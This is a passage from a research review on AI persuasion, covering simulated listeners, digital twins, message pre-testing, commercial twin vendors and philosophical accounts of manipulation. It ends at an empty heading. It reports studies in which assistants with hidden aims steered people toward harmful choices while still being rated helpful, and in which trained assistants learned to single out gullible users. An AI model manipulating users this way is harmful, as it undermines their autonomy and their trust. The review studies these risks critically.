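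People were easier to persuade partly because they cooperated. They could say what they wanted without being asked, and accept the persuader's proposal when it suited them as well as the alternative. In the experiment with assigned values, their choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been. So some of o3's successful persuasion helped its targets or did them no harm.

These results suggest that a fluent persuader can often succeed without a model of its listener. If so, rehearsing each reply may add little in an ordinary conversation. But the results also suggest that the right information about a person, which a digital twin or an assistant's memory might supply, could help a persuader a great deal. When targets followed their own values, o3's success rose from 43% to 94% if it could see what they knew and valued. This comparison is small, with 23 games without that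 information and 18 with it, and the difference is no longer significant when the researchers include games they had excluded because targets' first choices did not fit their stated values. When targets were assigned values, the rise from 51% to 66% was not significant.

The game was also designed so that the best message depended on the individual. Political arguments, by contrast, may work much the same way on most people, which would explain why Hackenburg and colleagues gained so little by telling the persuader what a participant thought and why.

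Much stronger models have appeared since o3, so its failure with the program does not show what current models can do either. Its lead over people may not be typical of its generation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between language models and human persuaders, though results varied widely between studies.

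A persuader whose objective conflicts with the user's may not need special tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with an assistant. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One assistant tried to help, another had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. In emotional dilemmas, such as a conflict with a friend, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful assistant, 42.3% with the hidden aim alone and 41.5% with the tactics added.

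Most participants rated all three assistants as helpful. In the emotional dilemmas, 86.4% found the assistant with only a hidden aim helpful, compared with 87.1% for the honest one. This supports the earlier doubt about GDP-Zero's human test, in which people rated how manipulative a chatbot had been. It also suggests that an assistant's objective can do more harm than any refinement in how it pursues that objective, at least when participants have nothing real at stake.

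### Simulated listeners that are too easy to persuade

Developers who rehearse persuasion on simulated listeners need those listeners to resist bad arguments. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested this with a persuader that offers no arguments and repeats the same sentence at every turn, stating either that the claim under discussion is true or that it is false.

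When an ordinary language model played the listener, this sentence shifted its belief by an average of 7.6 points out of 100 more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repeating the sentence shifted the simulated listener's belief by 89 points, while GPT-5 shifted it by less than one.

The researchers then built a listener with explicit beliefs. For the claim that social media make people stupid, one supporting belief might be that short videos reduce attention. Each belief has a probability in a Bayesian network, so a change in one affects those linked to it. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into arguments and identifies which beliefs each one concerns. A program then updates the probabilities, giving more weight to the kind of argument the listener responds to best, whether logic, emotion or authority. Finally, a language model writes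 a reply that fits the new beliefs. This listener moved 6.9 points less in response to the repeated sentence than in response to GPT-5.

The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked best. The researchers ranked the repeated sentence against five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. It came second out of six with the ordinary simulated listener, first when the researchers described the belief network to a language model but did not use the network to update the model's beliefs, and last with the full belief network. A developer who trained with either of the first two listeners could therefore reward bare assertion.

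The evidence that the belief network resembles people is mixed. A language model that read the conversations scored it 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary simulated listener. But the belief network was only slightly better than the ordinary listener at matching people's final beliefs. Moore and colleagues started each simulator from a real person's beliefs and compared its final beliefs with those of people who had started from similar ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the belief network and 0.145 for the ordinary listener. They call this a pilot signal. The contest between persuaders used only simulated listeners, so it does not show how real people would respond to the repeated sentence. The researchers leave open whether a persuader that does well in simulation also does well with people.

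In experiments with people, GPT-5 talked to participants who reported their belief after every message. Of the 84 people whose reports the researchers analysed, 44 barely changed their belief. The other 40 tended to change theirs a lot early on and then partly return to their original view. A simulator has to reproduce both patterns, which it would miss if it matched only the average change.

Another way to make simulated listeners less uniform is to give each an equation for changing its mind. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, did this with simulated courts that hear evidence from historical London trials. One of their rules, from the economist David Grether, can be written as

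$$\text{new odds}=(\text{old odds})^{\alpha}\times(\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta}.$$

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. When both exponents are 1, the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose the court considers guilt and innocence equally likely, then hears evidence that is four times more likely under guilt. A Bayesian court would put the probability of guilt at 80%. A court with *β* = 0.5 would react too weakly and put it at 67%. A court with *α* above 1 gives too much weight to what it already believed.

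Small persuader models trained with a mix of simulated listener types changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only with Bayesian listeners, even when the listener in the test was GPT-5-mini. This is some evidence that varying the simulated audience helps, although the result may not hold for human listeners.

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models can influence simulated clients with detailed profiles, offers more direct support for simulated listeners. To check the simulation, the researchers had five people describe themselves and then debate a persuasive language model in 50 conversations. Simulated copies based on the self-descriptions debated the same model on the same topics. Another language model scored how far the persuader had influenced each listener. The scores for people and their copies had a correlation of 0.45, and the average scores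 were close, at 4.94 out of 9 for the people and 4.77 for the copies.

This correlation shows moderate agreement, but it does not establish that the copies' views changed when the people's did. The scores were a language model's judgement of the transcripts, not the participants' own reports. Some topics may be easier to argue about, which would raise the correlation even if the copies captured nothing about the individuals. With only five participants, one or two unusual people could have a large effect on the result.

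A second check used real debates from ChangeMyView, where users mark replies that changed their view. The researchers removed the user's last message, had a simulated client write a replacement, and used the scoring model to rate how persuaded the client seemed. When they compared a conversation that had changed the user's view with one that had not, the successful one scored higher 66.9% of the time if the client had a profile and 60.5% if it did not, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulations contained some information about real persuasion, but the client could read the user's earlier messages, which may have hinted at the outcome.

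Persuaders in *Ψ-Bench* influenced simulated clients 18% more, on average, when they could read the client's profile. With real people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added 0.43 points, less than 5% of their average effect. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if simulated people follow their profiles more closely than real people do. A developer who tested personalisation only in simulation would probably overestimate its value.

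### Predicting which argument a person will find convincing

Rehearsal depends on ranking candidate messages correctly. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this for individuals. The researchers asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants read three Reddit comments, gave their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then simulated each participant, using the person's first view, familiarity with the topic, demographic facts and personality traits.

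The models' rankings of the comments were almost unrelated to the participants'. The study measures agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of comment pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. The six models' averages ranged from −0.036 to 0.020. Given two comments, even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would therefore pick the one the person found more convincing about 51% of the time.

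The models also tended to favour the same comments whichever person they were simulating, whereas real participants disagreed about which comments were convincing.

The simulations of opinion change were better, but only because the models knew each person's starting views. Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias in the final views, but their average error for an individual ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 on a five-point scale. The simulated people changed their minds more often than real ones, but by smaller amounts. When the models had to guess the starting views from demographics and personality, all six produced final views that differed significantly from the real ones. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors could build up over a long simulation, since each round starts from the views the last one produced. The same problem could affect lookahead planning over several turns.

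Removing the demographic facts and personality traits did not consistently change accuracy, so an assistant may learn more by asking users what they already think than by collecting general facts about them.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports a similar weakness with single replies to real posts. Eight language models judged whether each reply would change the view of the person who wrote the post, and all eight models' judgments agreed only slightly with what had happened. Telling a model to play the person, instead of judging from outside, changed the kinds of mistakes it made.

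These results seem to conflict with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, whose reward model must have ranked replies better than chance to produce its gain. The main difference may be the training data. The reward model learned from tens of thousands of conversations in which researchers had measured the change in opinion, whereas Pohl and colleagues' models had only a description of the person and general knowledge. Finding replies that work on people in general is also easier than predicting one person's ranking of three comments.

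### How much pre-testing can gain

The benefit of pre-testing depends on how well the simulation ranks the candidates, how much the candidates really differ and how many there are. Suppose an organisation has *N* messages. Write *y* for a message's real effect on the audience, with average *m* and standard deviation *s* across the candidates. Write *x* for its simulated effect, rescaled to have average 0 and standard deviation 1. If *x* and *y* have correlation *r* and a linear relationship, the expected real effect of a message with simulated effect *x* is

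$$E[y\mid x]=m+r\,s\,x.$$

The organisation sends the message with the highest *x*. If the simulated effects follow a normal distribution, that highest value is on average $e_N$, the expected maximum of *N* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected gain over sending a candidate at random is therefore

$$\text{gain}=r\,s\,e_N.$$

For 100 candidates, $e_N$ is 2.51. If *s* is 2 points of opinion change, a correlation of 0.2 gives a gain of 0.2 × 2 × 2.51 = 1.0 point, and a correlation of 0.6 gives 3.0 points. The table shows the gain for other numbers of candidates, with *s* still at 2.

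| Candidates | $e_N$ | Gain if *r* = 0.2 | Gain if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.0 point | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.3 points | 3.9 points |

Writing more candidates brings diminishing returns. An organisation gains more from ten candidates with a correlation of 0.6 than from 1,000 candidates with a correlation of 0.2. Even a perfect simulation doesn't help if all the candidates work equally well, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation for the small gains with commercial models.

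Their results give a rough idea of realistic values for *r* × *s*. With 12 candidates, $e_N$ is 1.63, so a gain of 2.32 points would require *r* × *s* to be about 1.4 if the persuader had made a single choice. It chose again at every turn, so each choice probably contributed less. The same calculation gives about 0.4 for the commercial models in the last experiment, where there were 20 candidates and the gain was 0.80 points.

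The formula assumes that the candidates are independent draws from one pool and that *s* is the spread of their true effects. An experiment with few participants will show a larger spread because chance differences add to the real ones. The gain is also relative to a random candidate, which an organisation with a good copywriter would not have sent, so simulation may add less there.

The most doubtful assumption is that *r* stays the same among the highest-scoring messages. A large pool is more likely to contain a message that exploits a quirk of the simulator, like Moore and colleagues' repeated sentence, and the organisation will send that message because it scores highest. The real gain could then be far below the formula's estimate, or negative.

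If a simulation makes every effect five times too large, *r* is unchanged and the organisation still picks the same message. But it will expect far too much from that message and may pay for a campaign that was not worth running.

The correlations in most studies of digital twins cannot be used as *r* in the formula, because *r* is measured across messages. The average of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues report, for example, is measured across people. If message A moves everyone by one point and message B moves everyone by three, a simulation that predicts exactly this is perfect for choosing between the messages, even though it predicts no differences between people. Twins could also correctly identify the most persuadable people and be useless for choosing what to say to them.

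The correlation of 0.92 in Park and colleagues' interview study is closer to the right quantity, because it compares the sizes of different effects. But it covers only five experiments on unrelated subjects, which differ from each other much more than versions of one advertisement do. Pohl and colleagues compare messages on the same topic, but they measure how convincing an individual found each message, not how much it changed opinions across an audience. Neither figure can therefore be used directly in the formula.

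The formula also applies to a single user, where *s* is the spread of the candidates' effects on that person and *r* is the correlation for that person. One person's reactions may vary more between messages than an audience's average reaction does, which would raise *s* and make a good twin valuable. But one person's reactions are also harder to predict, so *r* is likely to be lower. If *r* is near zero, as Pohl and colleagues' rankings suggest for models given only a short description of the person, rehearsing on the twin gains almost nothing.

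### Rehearsed and unrehearsed messages for the same person

None of these trials gave the same people both rehearsed and unrehearsed persuasive messages, and none rehearsed on a digital twin of the person it then tried to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest by giving their reward model the listener's personal details, but they compared different groups of participants. In Suh and colleagues' writing experiment, the same people compared replies from assistants with and without simulated practice, but the assistants were helping them write and had practised on users in general.

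A direct test would need several issues per person, because someone who has changed their mind about an issue cannot be tested on it again from their original view. For each issue, the researchers could randomly choose whether to send the message that did best with the person's own twin, the message that did best with a stranger's twin, or a message picked without any simulation. Comparing the effects of the first two would show how much knowledge of the individual adds, and comparing the last two would show how much rehearsal adds without that knowledge. The trial might have to be large, since Hackenburg and colleagues needed tens of thousands of participants to measure a benefit of 0.43 points, but comparing the messages' effects within each person should reduce the number.

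## What is on record about use by companies and assistants

Companies already test products and messages on simulated people before showing them to real ones. Most published examples use personas that stand for a group of customers, but some firms now sell twins of real people who have given interviews or answered surveys. The company usually then addresses a much larger audience than the people it simulated. None of the companies below reports using an assistant that rehearses on a twin of its own user, where the person simulated is also the person who receives the message.

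### Twelve tests for industry partners

Zhu and colleagues describe in detail twelve commercial pre-testing studies they ran for unnamed industry partners. They keep the partners' materials and the individual records confidential. Language models produced every response in the table.

| Subject | Simulated people | A main result |
|---|---|---|
| Music and wellbeing service | 1,000 young users | Opening with a question about the user's feelings earned the most trust |
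| Clinical-trial screening | 800 specialists | Pharmacists checked drug compatibility first, and molecular specialists checked genetic evidence |
| Subscription box | 500 women | Acceptance fell from 51% to 17% when the introductory price rose from $39.99 to $49.99 |
| Immunology research | 1,000 scientists | Priorities differed by profession |
| Remote inspections | 1,000 customers, 1,000 agents | Distrust of the agent deterred customers far more than price did |
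| Professional network | 1,000 professionals | 97.6% found the sign-up page, but 0.9% would register |
| Workplace survey | 114 workers | Supportive workplaces produced more favourable answers |
| Industrial software website | 1,900 visitors | "Try for free" links led to sales forms that visitors did not expect |
| Accounting contract | 400 business clients | New payment and liability terms raised acceptance |
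| Healthcare in India | 900 adults | 86.7% named cost as a barrier |
| Home assistant | 50 people, four versions of each | The assistant met wishes for comfort more often than wishes to run the air conditioning less |
| Car assistant | 50 people, four versions of each | When cancelling a stop, users who volunteered their preferences got better service |

Some of the results are suspiciously uniform. In the Indian study, 212 personas gave complete enough answers for the researchers to score whether they took their medicine properly, and none did. Distance was a barrier for 86.5% of rural personas and 2.7% of urban ones. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some responses look nearly universal. Zhu and colleagues had no human answers to compare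 with the personas' answers, so they cannot tell how much of this pattern is real.

The choice of language model also affected the results. In the study of remote inspections, two OpenAI models generated answers for the same customers in the same situations. Distrust was the main obstacle in both sets of answers, but the prices chosen matched only 27.0% of the time and differed by an average of $25.40. The estimated share of customers for whom the service was relevant was at least 97% in every situation with one model, but ranged from 31% to 75% with the other. A partner could reasonably use this study to decide what to ask real customers, but not to forecast sales.

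### Choosing an opening message

The music case is the closest to rehearsing what an assistant says. The provider wanted a first message that would encourage young people to begin a "personalized journey" without losing their trust. Zhu and colleagues compared a message that emphasised science, one in the voice of a warm companion, and one that began by asking how the user felt. Each persona saw the messages in separate trials. The table shows how the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, differed from those for the science message.

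| Message | Simulator | Trust | Willingness to begin | Confidence in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about feelings | Claude Opus 5 | +0.230 | +0.151 | +0.861 |
| Asks about feelings | GPT-5.6-Sol | +0.252 | +0.272 | +0.488 |
| Asks about feelings | GPT-5.6-Sol, no personas | +0.035 | +0.351 | +0.722 |
| Warm companion | Claude Opus 5 | −0.208 | −0.307 | −0.161 |
| Warm companion | GPT-5.6-Sol | −0.093 | −0.077 | −0.289 |
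| Warm companion | GPT-5.6-Sol, no personas | −0.640 | −0.599 | −0.209 |

All three versions of the simulation ranked the messages in the same order, so the provider would have picked the same message without any personas. The personas mainly changed the estimated effect sizes.

The real differences could be tiny. If these personas exaggerated effects by a factor of 8.2, as the demographic simulations in Park and colleagues' interview study did, the trust gain of 0.252 points would shrink to 0.03. Detecting a gain that small would take more than 15,000 real users per message, assuming their ratings had a standard deviation of one point.

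Zhu and colleagues measured trust and willingness to begin, and checked for unwanted side effects by measuring comfort and confidence in privacy. Confidence in privacy reflects how safe a message makes people feel, not how the service handles what they disclose. None of the scores measured whether the service improved anyone's wellbeing. Zhu and colleagues recommend piloting an optional question about feelings, but do not claim that it increases real uptake or has any therapeutic benefit.

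### When removing the personas reversed the answer

In the accounting case, leaving out the personas changed which engagement letter the simulation recommended. An engagement letter is the contract between an accounting firm and its client. One revision changed the payment schedule, another raised the limit on the firm's liability, and a third did both. The researchers counted a simulated client as accepting if it would sign the letter as it stood or ask only for minor changes.

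With personas, GPT-5.6-Sol accepted the letter with both changes in 28.75% of trials and the letter with only the liability change in 11.50%, a difference of +17.25 percentage points. Without personas, it accepted them in 30.75% and 46.25% of trials, a difference of −15.50 points. Based on these results, the firm would have changed both terms if it had used personas and only the liability limit if it had not. Zhu and colleagues caution that the prompts were also assembled differently in the two conditions, so the missing personas may not be the only cause of the reversal. The results still show that a simulation's set-up can change which version is accepted more often.

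The mix of personas also affected the totals. Zhu and colleagues made 100 of the 400 clients hostile, and none of them accepted the letter with both changes. The overall acceptance rate of 28.75% therefore amounts to 38% of the other 300. The mix was not designed to match real clients, who may include far fewer hostile people.

### Testing an assistant on types of user

In the home and car cases, the simulated users gave instructions to an assistant. The researchers varied each user's preference and whether the user mentioned it without being asked. A program checked whether the assistant satisfied the preference.

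The home assistant controlled devices such as thermostats, fans and blinds. Across two tasks and three simulators, it satisfied users who put comfort first 37 to 81 percentage points more often than users who wanted to run the air conditioning less. The car assistant did better by 18 to 44 points when users volunteered their preferences while cancelling a stop. When the task was adding a breakfast stop, volunteering preferences helped with some simulators but not with others.

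A developer could respond by making the assistant ask about preferences more often, which Zhu and colleagues suggest testing next. This would be rehearsal with an objective that favours the user. But the personas represent types of user, so the assistant would learn a general habit of asking rather than predict what a particular driver will say.

### Simulated populations for sale

Aaru sells simulated populations. According to its *How a simulation works*, the company combines public statistics with licensed records of purchases, visits to places, web searches and media use, and clients can add their own customer data. It learns which traits occur together and generates complete profiles, so that a simulated population does not, for example, have classrooms full of retired people. Aaru says that the transaction records are anonymised and that its results are "not a promise about any named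 person".

Advertisers use these simulated populations to choose audiences and messages. CDP Institute's *Interpublic Embeds Human Simulations in Marketing Campaign Design* reports that Acxiom, a unit of the advertising group Interpublic, did this with Aaru, and that the companies then planned to add the simulations to Interpublic's marketing platform.

As evidence of accuracy, Aaru cites a test in which the consultancy EY asked it to reproduce a survey of 3,600 wealthy investors without seeing the results. Aaru reports a median rank correlation of 0.90 over 53 questions and an average difference of 7.1 percentage points per question. Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. It is unclear from Aaru's account whether it calculated the correlation across the answer options for each question. If it did, swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five options would give exactly 0.90.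 The 7.1-point difference is more informative for pre-testing, because reactions to two versions of a message may differ by much less.

Aaru also claims credit for some of the simulation's disagreements with the survey. In the survey, 82% of heirs said they would keep their parents' financial adviser, while the simulation predicted 43%. Aaru cites industry studies in which 20% to 30% keep the adviser, and concludes that its simulation came closer than the survey to what people do. That may be right, but the test is less demanding if both agreement and disagreement with the survey can count in the simulation's favour. A better test would specify in advance which questions the simulation should answer differently from the survey. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026) cites Aaru's wrong forecast of the 2024 US election as a warning that reproducing past results does not guarantee good predictions.

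### Twins of panel members and customers

Simile builds simulations, or "twins", of real individuals from data about them. Three of its founders co-wrote the interview study. The company raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). One client, the American pharmacy and health company CVS Health, used 400,000 twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, which may benefit patients' health but can also increase a pharmacy's sales.

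Joon Sung Park, Simile's chief executive, describes the company's service in *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview. A client names a population to study. Simile reaches real people through polling companies, interviews and surveys them, and builds agents that the client can question about new products or messages. Clients usually test five to ten ideas, and Park hopes to let them test 1,000 ideas on 1,000 groups. By the formula for pre-testing, raising the number of ideas from 10 to 1,000 would roughly double the expected gain if the simulation stayed equally accurate.

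Simile's clients also rehearse earnings calls, in which executives answer questions from financial analysts. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Park told Bloomberg the model predicted eight of ten questions on one simulated call. The analysts who follow a company are a small, known group, so this use may come closer than ordinary market research to simulating particular people.

Simile claims an accuracy of 85% to 99%, and Dina notes that these figures are the company's own. Park traces the 85% to the interview study, in which giving everyone the most common answer would have scored 75% on the same scale. For group results, Park uses a measure called total variation distance:

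$$\text{TVD}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of real people who choose option *i*, and $q_i$ is the simulated share. Park considers a distance below 0.15 "quite strong evidence" for making decisions. Suppose 45% of real customers prefer message A and 55% prefer message B, but 58% of simulated customers prefer A. The distance is 0.13, which is within Park's threshold, but a client who followed the simulation would send the less popular message.

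The polling company Gallup supplies some of Simile's data and is testing the method independently. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter report that about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel gave in-depth interviews starting in autumn 2025. On questions close to the interview topics, the simulated population results were good enough "to warrant continued exploration". Gallup has not yet established how much accuracy falls on less familiar topics, and it will not use the simulations for its published population estimates. In February 2026, Simile was already advertising its Gallup-based platform on its website as "empirically validated", a stronger claim than Gallup's own.

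Panel members chose to give interviews, but the companies do not explain what else the members agreed to. Marlar and Ritter do not give the terms of consent, such as whether members can withdraw their twins or learn what clients ask the twins. Simile's *The Simulation Company* describes agents "based on real humans" without mentioning consent. Park says that Simile is discussing how to use clients' existing customer data "in a responsible and ethical way", and gives the example of CVS's 90 million customers. Unlike panel members, who expect researchers to study their answers, people who collect a prescription may not expect to become part of a simulation.

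In its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study*, StatSocial advertises anonymised twins based on the observed behaviour, interests and demographics of more than 100 million American adults. With so many people, few can have given an interview for the purpose. The company's chief executive told Research Live that marketers can learn how audiences are likely to respond "before campaigns ever go live" (*StatSocial launches digital twins*).

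The polling company YouGov has tested twins of its panel members against the members themselves. According to an AI-generated summary of its announcement, 90% of the twins' predictions were within one point on a five-point scale, and 58% were exactly right. The looser standard is easy to meet, since a twin that always answered 3 would be within one point of everyone who answered 2, 3 or 4. According to the same summary, 75% of members said their twins' written answers described their views, so at least some people have been able to inspect their own copies. An independent study covered by Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, found that twins do not yet replicate the views of the individual people they model.

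### The user in the conversation

An assistant maker could rehearse conversations on simulated copies of its users mostly with existing technology. Assistants with a memory feature can keep notes about a user and look up old conversations, which may show how that user reacted to earlier replies. Researchers have built the other parts, such as user simulators, Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model for live conversations, and Zeng and colleagues' method for revising drafts.

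Some assistant makers also collect material that resembles the data behind commercial twins. Anthropic interviews Claude users through a research tool called Anthropic Interviewer and keeps their answers, along with account data and details of their participation. The tool's privacy policy cites legitimate interests and, where Anthropic asks for it, consent as legal grounds for using the data, and it allows Anthropic to share the data with selected outside researchers and journalists. According to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), OpenAI has people read users' prompts to help improve its models, and the prompts can contain sensitive personal information. Neither practice is rehearsal or shows that the company has built a copy of any user.

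An assistant maker could also buy predictions from another company instead of building its own simulator. YouGov (2026) advertises that its understanding of real people is available to "businesses and AI agents". An assistant could in principle consult such a service about people similar to its user.

People outside the company may be unable to tell whether an assistant chose a reply by following a stored preference or by predicting the user's reaction. If a user once asked for short answers, the assistant may give a short reply because of that request, or because a short draft did better than longer ones when tested on a simulated user. The discarded drafts, the predicted reactions and the objective used to choose between drafts all stay on the company's servers. Users could not tell from a memory page that lists stored facts whether the company also uses those facts to predict their reactions.

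The public record therefore shows pre-testing on groups and the sale of twins, but not whether any consumer assistant rehearses live on a copy of its own user. Anthropic's documents on its interview tool and the leaked OpenAI documents do not address that question. Establishing that no company has disclosed the practice would require a systematic search of what OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and other makers publish about memory, personalisation, advertising and testing. Finding nothing would still be weak evidence that the practice does not exist, because a company could rehearse replies without announcing it.

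## What pre-tested persuasion does to autonomy

Every sentence in a rehearsed message may be true, and the user remains free to ignore it. If rehearsal wrongs the user, it must do so through how it shapes their decision. Philosophers and lawyers argued about this kind of influence for years before assistants could simulate a reader. They wrote mostly about targeted advertising, but much of what they wrote also applies to rehearsal.

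### Autonomy and manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes autonomy as deciding for reasons that one recognises and endorses as one's own. This takes competence, which is the ability to think through the options and act on the result. It also takes authenticity, which means that on reflection one would stand by the values and goals behind the choice. People do not have to reflect on each decision, and rarely do, but they must be able to give a rough account of their reasons if asked, and to accept that account. Emotions, habits and upbringing can all play a part in an autonomous decision, so influence by other people does not by itself reduce autonomy.

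Their longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), defines manipulation as hidden influence. Someone who persuades offers reasons or incentives openly, and someone who coerces removes every acceptable alternative, but in both cases the other person knows they are being influenced. A manipulator influences people in ways they are unaware of and could not easily discover, and those who find out afterwards feel "played".

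Other philosophers locate the problem in the target's reasoning. Allen Wood argues that manipulation gets around a person's rational decision-making. Robert Noggle describes it as moving beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals: beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things worth wanting, and emotions should suit the situation.

Two examples from Susser and colleagues show where these accounts disagree. In one, friends who want company parade fine martinis in front of someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In the other, friends of someone who worries about their weight quietly post true articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing the person will see them. On Noggle's account, the first group manipulates, because it creates a bad desire, and the second group does not. Susser and colleagues reach the opposite verdict in both cases, because the temptation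 is open and the articles are part of a covert plan.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people only need to be right in their ordinary assumptions about why a message is there and roughly how it works. Smokers understand that health officials want to inform and frighten them. If smokers learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to drive people from smoking to drinking, they would rightly feel manipulated.

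Sunstein defines an influence as manipulative if it does not "sufficiently" engage someone's capacity for reflection. The problem is that how much engagement is sufficient is already a moral question. Sunstein accepts that manipulating a kidnapper to save a victim could be justified. But if it is justified, the kidnapper presumably got as much engagement as he was owed, so the definition doesn't count it as manipulation.

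### The case that rehearsal is ordinary

People often rehearse what they will say on an imagined listener. A teacher who expects a pupil to confuse speed with acceleration picks an example that shows the difference. A doctor considers how a patient will take a diagnosis before deciding which fact to give first. A negotiator drops an opening line that the other side would hear as an insult. Tact depends on predicting such reactions and discarding the sentences that would hurt or confuse, and people don't generally think the listener is owed a list of the discarded ones. Predicting a reaction can't be manipulative in itself, because then speaking carelessly would be more respectful than choosing words with care.

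An assistant that refused to rehearse would still influence its user, because every reply puts something first and leaves something out. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use this argument to defend nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. They argue that whoever designs the choice will influence it anyway, and might as well do so for people's good.

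*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) gives the best example in favour of rehearsal, a hypothetical patient called Diego. A clinic treating him for depression and anxiety builds a model of him from therapy transcripts, clinicians' notes, prescriptions, sleep data and phone use, and tries out changes to his care on the model first. It tests whether a direct message about his avoidance would motivate him or deepen his shame, and whether involving his family would help him take his medicine or make him feel betrayed. A good therapist considers the same questions with less information. The clinic can try an insensitive message on the model without hurting anyone, which matters because trial and error on a depressed man can do real damage.

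Bonagiri and colleagues accept that such simulation may reduce harm, but they point out that the same prediction has other uses. Predicting what would shame Diego can help a therapist avoid shaming him, but it can also help a platform exploit his shame. An insurer could use the same model to estimate whether he will stick to his treatment. The comparison with tact therefore defends only some uses of rehearsal.

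### Where the comparison with tact breaks down

The user never sees the rejected drafts. A doctor's patients do not hear the rejected sentences either, but they know roughly how doctors choose their words, because they choose their own in the same way, and a doctor who is asked can usually explain. Someone who reads a friendly paragraph about renewing a subscription will assume that the assistant simply wrote an answer, and will not suspect that it chose the paragraph over 200 others for its predicted chance of getting them to pay. Choosing the paragraph this way defeats an ordinary assumption, as the bribed officials did in the cigarette example.

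Rehearsal would become less hidden if the public learned to expect it, as people have learned to expect advertising. Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation may be a matter of degree, depending on how well people understand the attempts to influence them. But they think a general notice would not be enough, because people would need to know who is trying to influence them, by what strategy and why in order to neutralise the influence.

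A person might imagine two or three reactions before speaking, but an assistant can test hundreds of drafts. The more it tests, the greater the expected effect of the best one, though each additional draft adds less. The user hears the chosen draft once, without having rehearsed a response. A customer can watch a pushy salesman try one line, fail and switch to another, and can learn from the failures what he is after. When an assistant rehearses, those failures happen with the simulated user, and the real user hears only the line that seemed to work.

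Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, describes how data changes a nudge. A speed hump is static, so it slows ambulances as well as speeding drivers. Google Maps is dynamic and works out a new route from the car's current position if the driver ignores its advice. Yeung calls dynamic nudges like this "hypernudges". They adjust to a person's behaviour and to trends in the whole population, and they send data back to the designer for other uses. A single hypernudge can reach millions of people at once. An assistant that rehearsed on a digital twin, observed the user's real reaction and updated the twin would fit this description closely.

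Yeung distinguishes two criticisms of such techniques. The first is that the designer may have an illegitimate motive. The second is that even a well-meaning designer who exploits people's irrational habits shows contempt for their ability to reason about their own affairs. Google Maps fares well against at least the first criticism, because the driver chose the destination. A user who asks an assistant for advice often hasn't settled on a goal, which leaves the assistant's maker much more room to choose one.

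Rehearsal can also exploit a weakness without anyone intending it to. In *Digital Market Manipulation*, Calo (2014) starts with the familiar trick of charging $9.99, which feels closer to $9 than to $10. Firms can use such a bias on everyone, but Calo argues that with enough data they can also find and exploit the ways each individual departs from rational choice. He concedes that sellers have always got a "feel" for their customers, but he thinks the scale is new. Psychologists and economists found several dozen biases by guessing at each one, testing it and then explaining it. Calo expects that searches through large datasets could turn up thousands.

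An assistant can choose drafts by their predicted results without guessing or explaining why a draft would work. In the training experiments, some assistants learned to single out gullible users without being told to look for them.

This is a problem for the hidden-influence account, because Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if someone intends to hide it. A company could reply that it asked for renewals and never meant to frighten lonely customers at night. But the same article defines manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Using models of individual customers to select messages that win renewals, without ever checking why the chosen messages work, seems to meet that definition.

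The missing explanation also makes pre-tested persuasion different from tact. A tactful doctor knows why she chose her words. If nobody at the company knows why a draft succeeded, nobody can explain its influence to the user, even if the company wants to be honest.

Current models are poor at predicting which argument will convince a particular person, so it is less clear how much of this applies today. The argument about hidden individual weaknesses is therefore stronger as a warning about future systems than as a description of current ones.

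### True statements chosen for their effect

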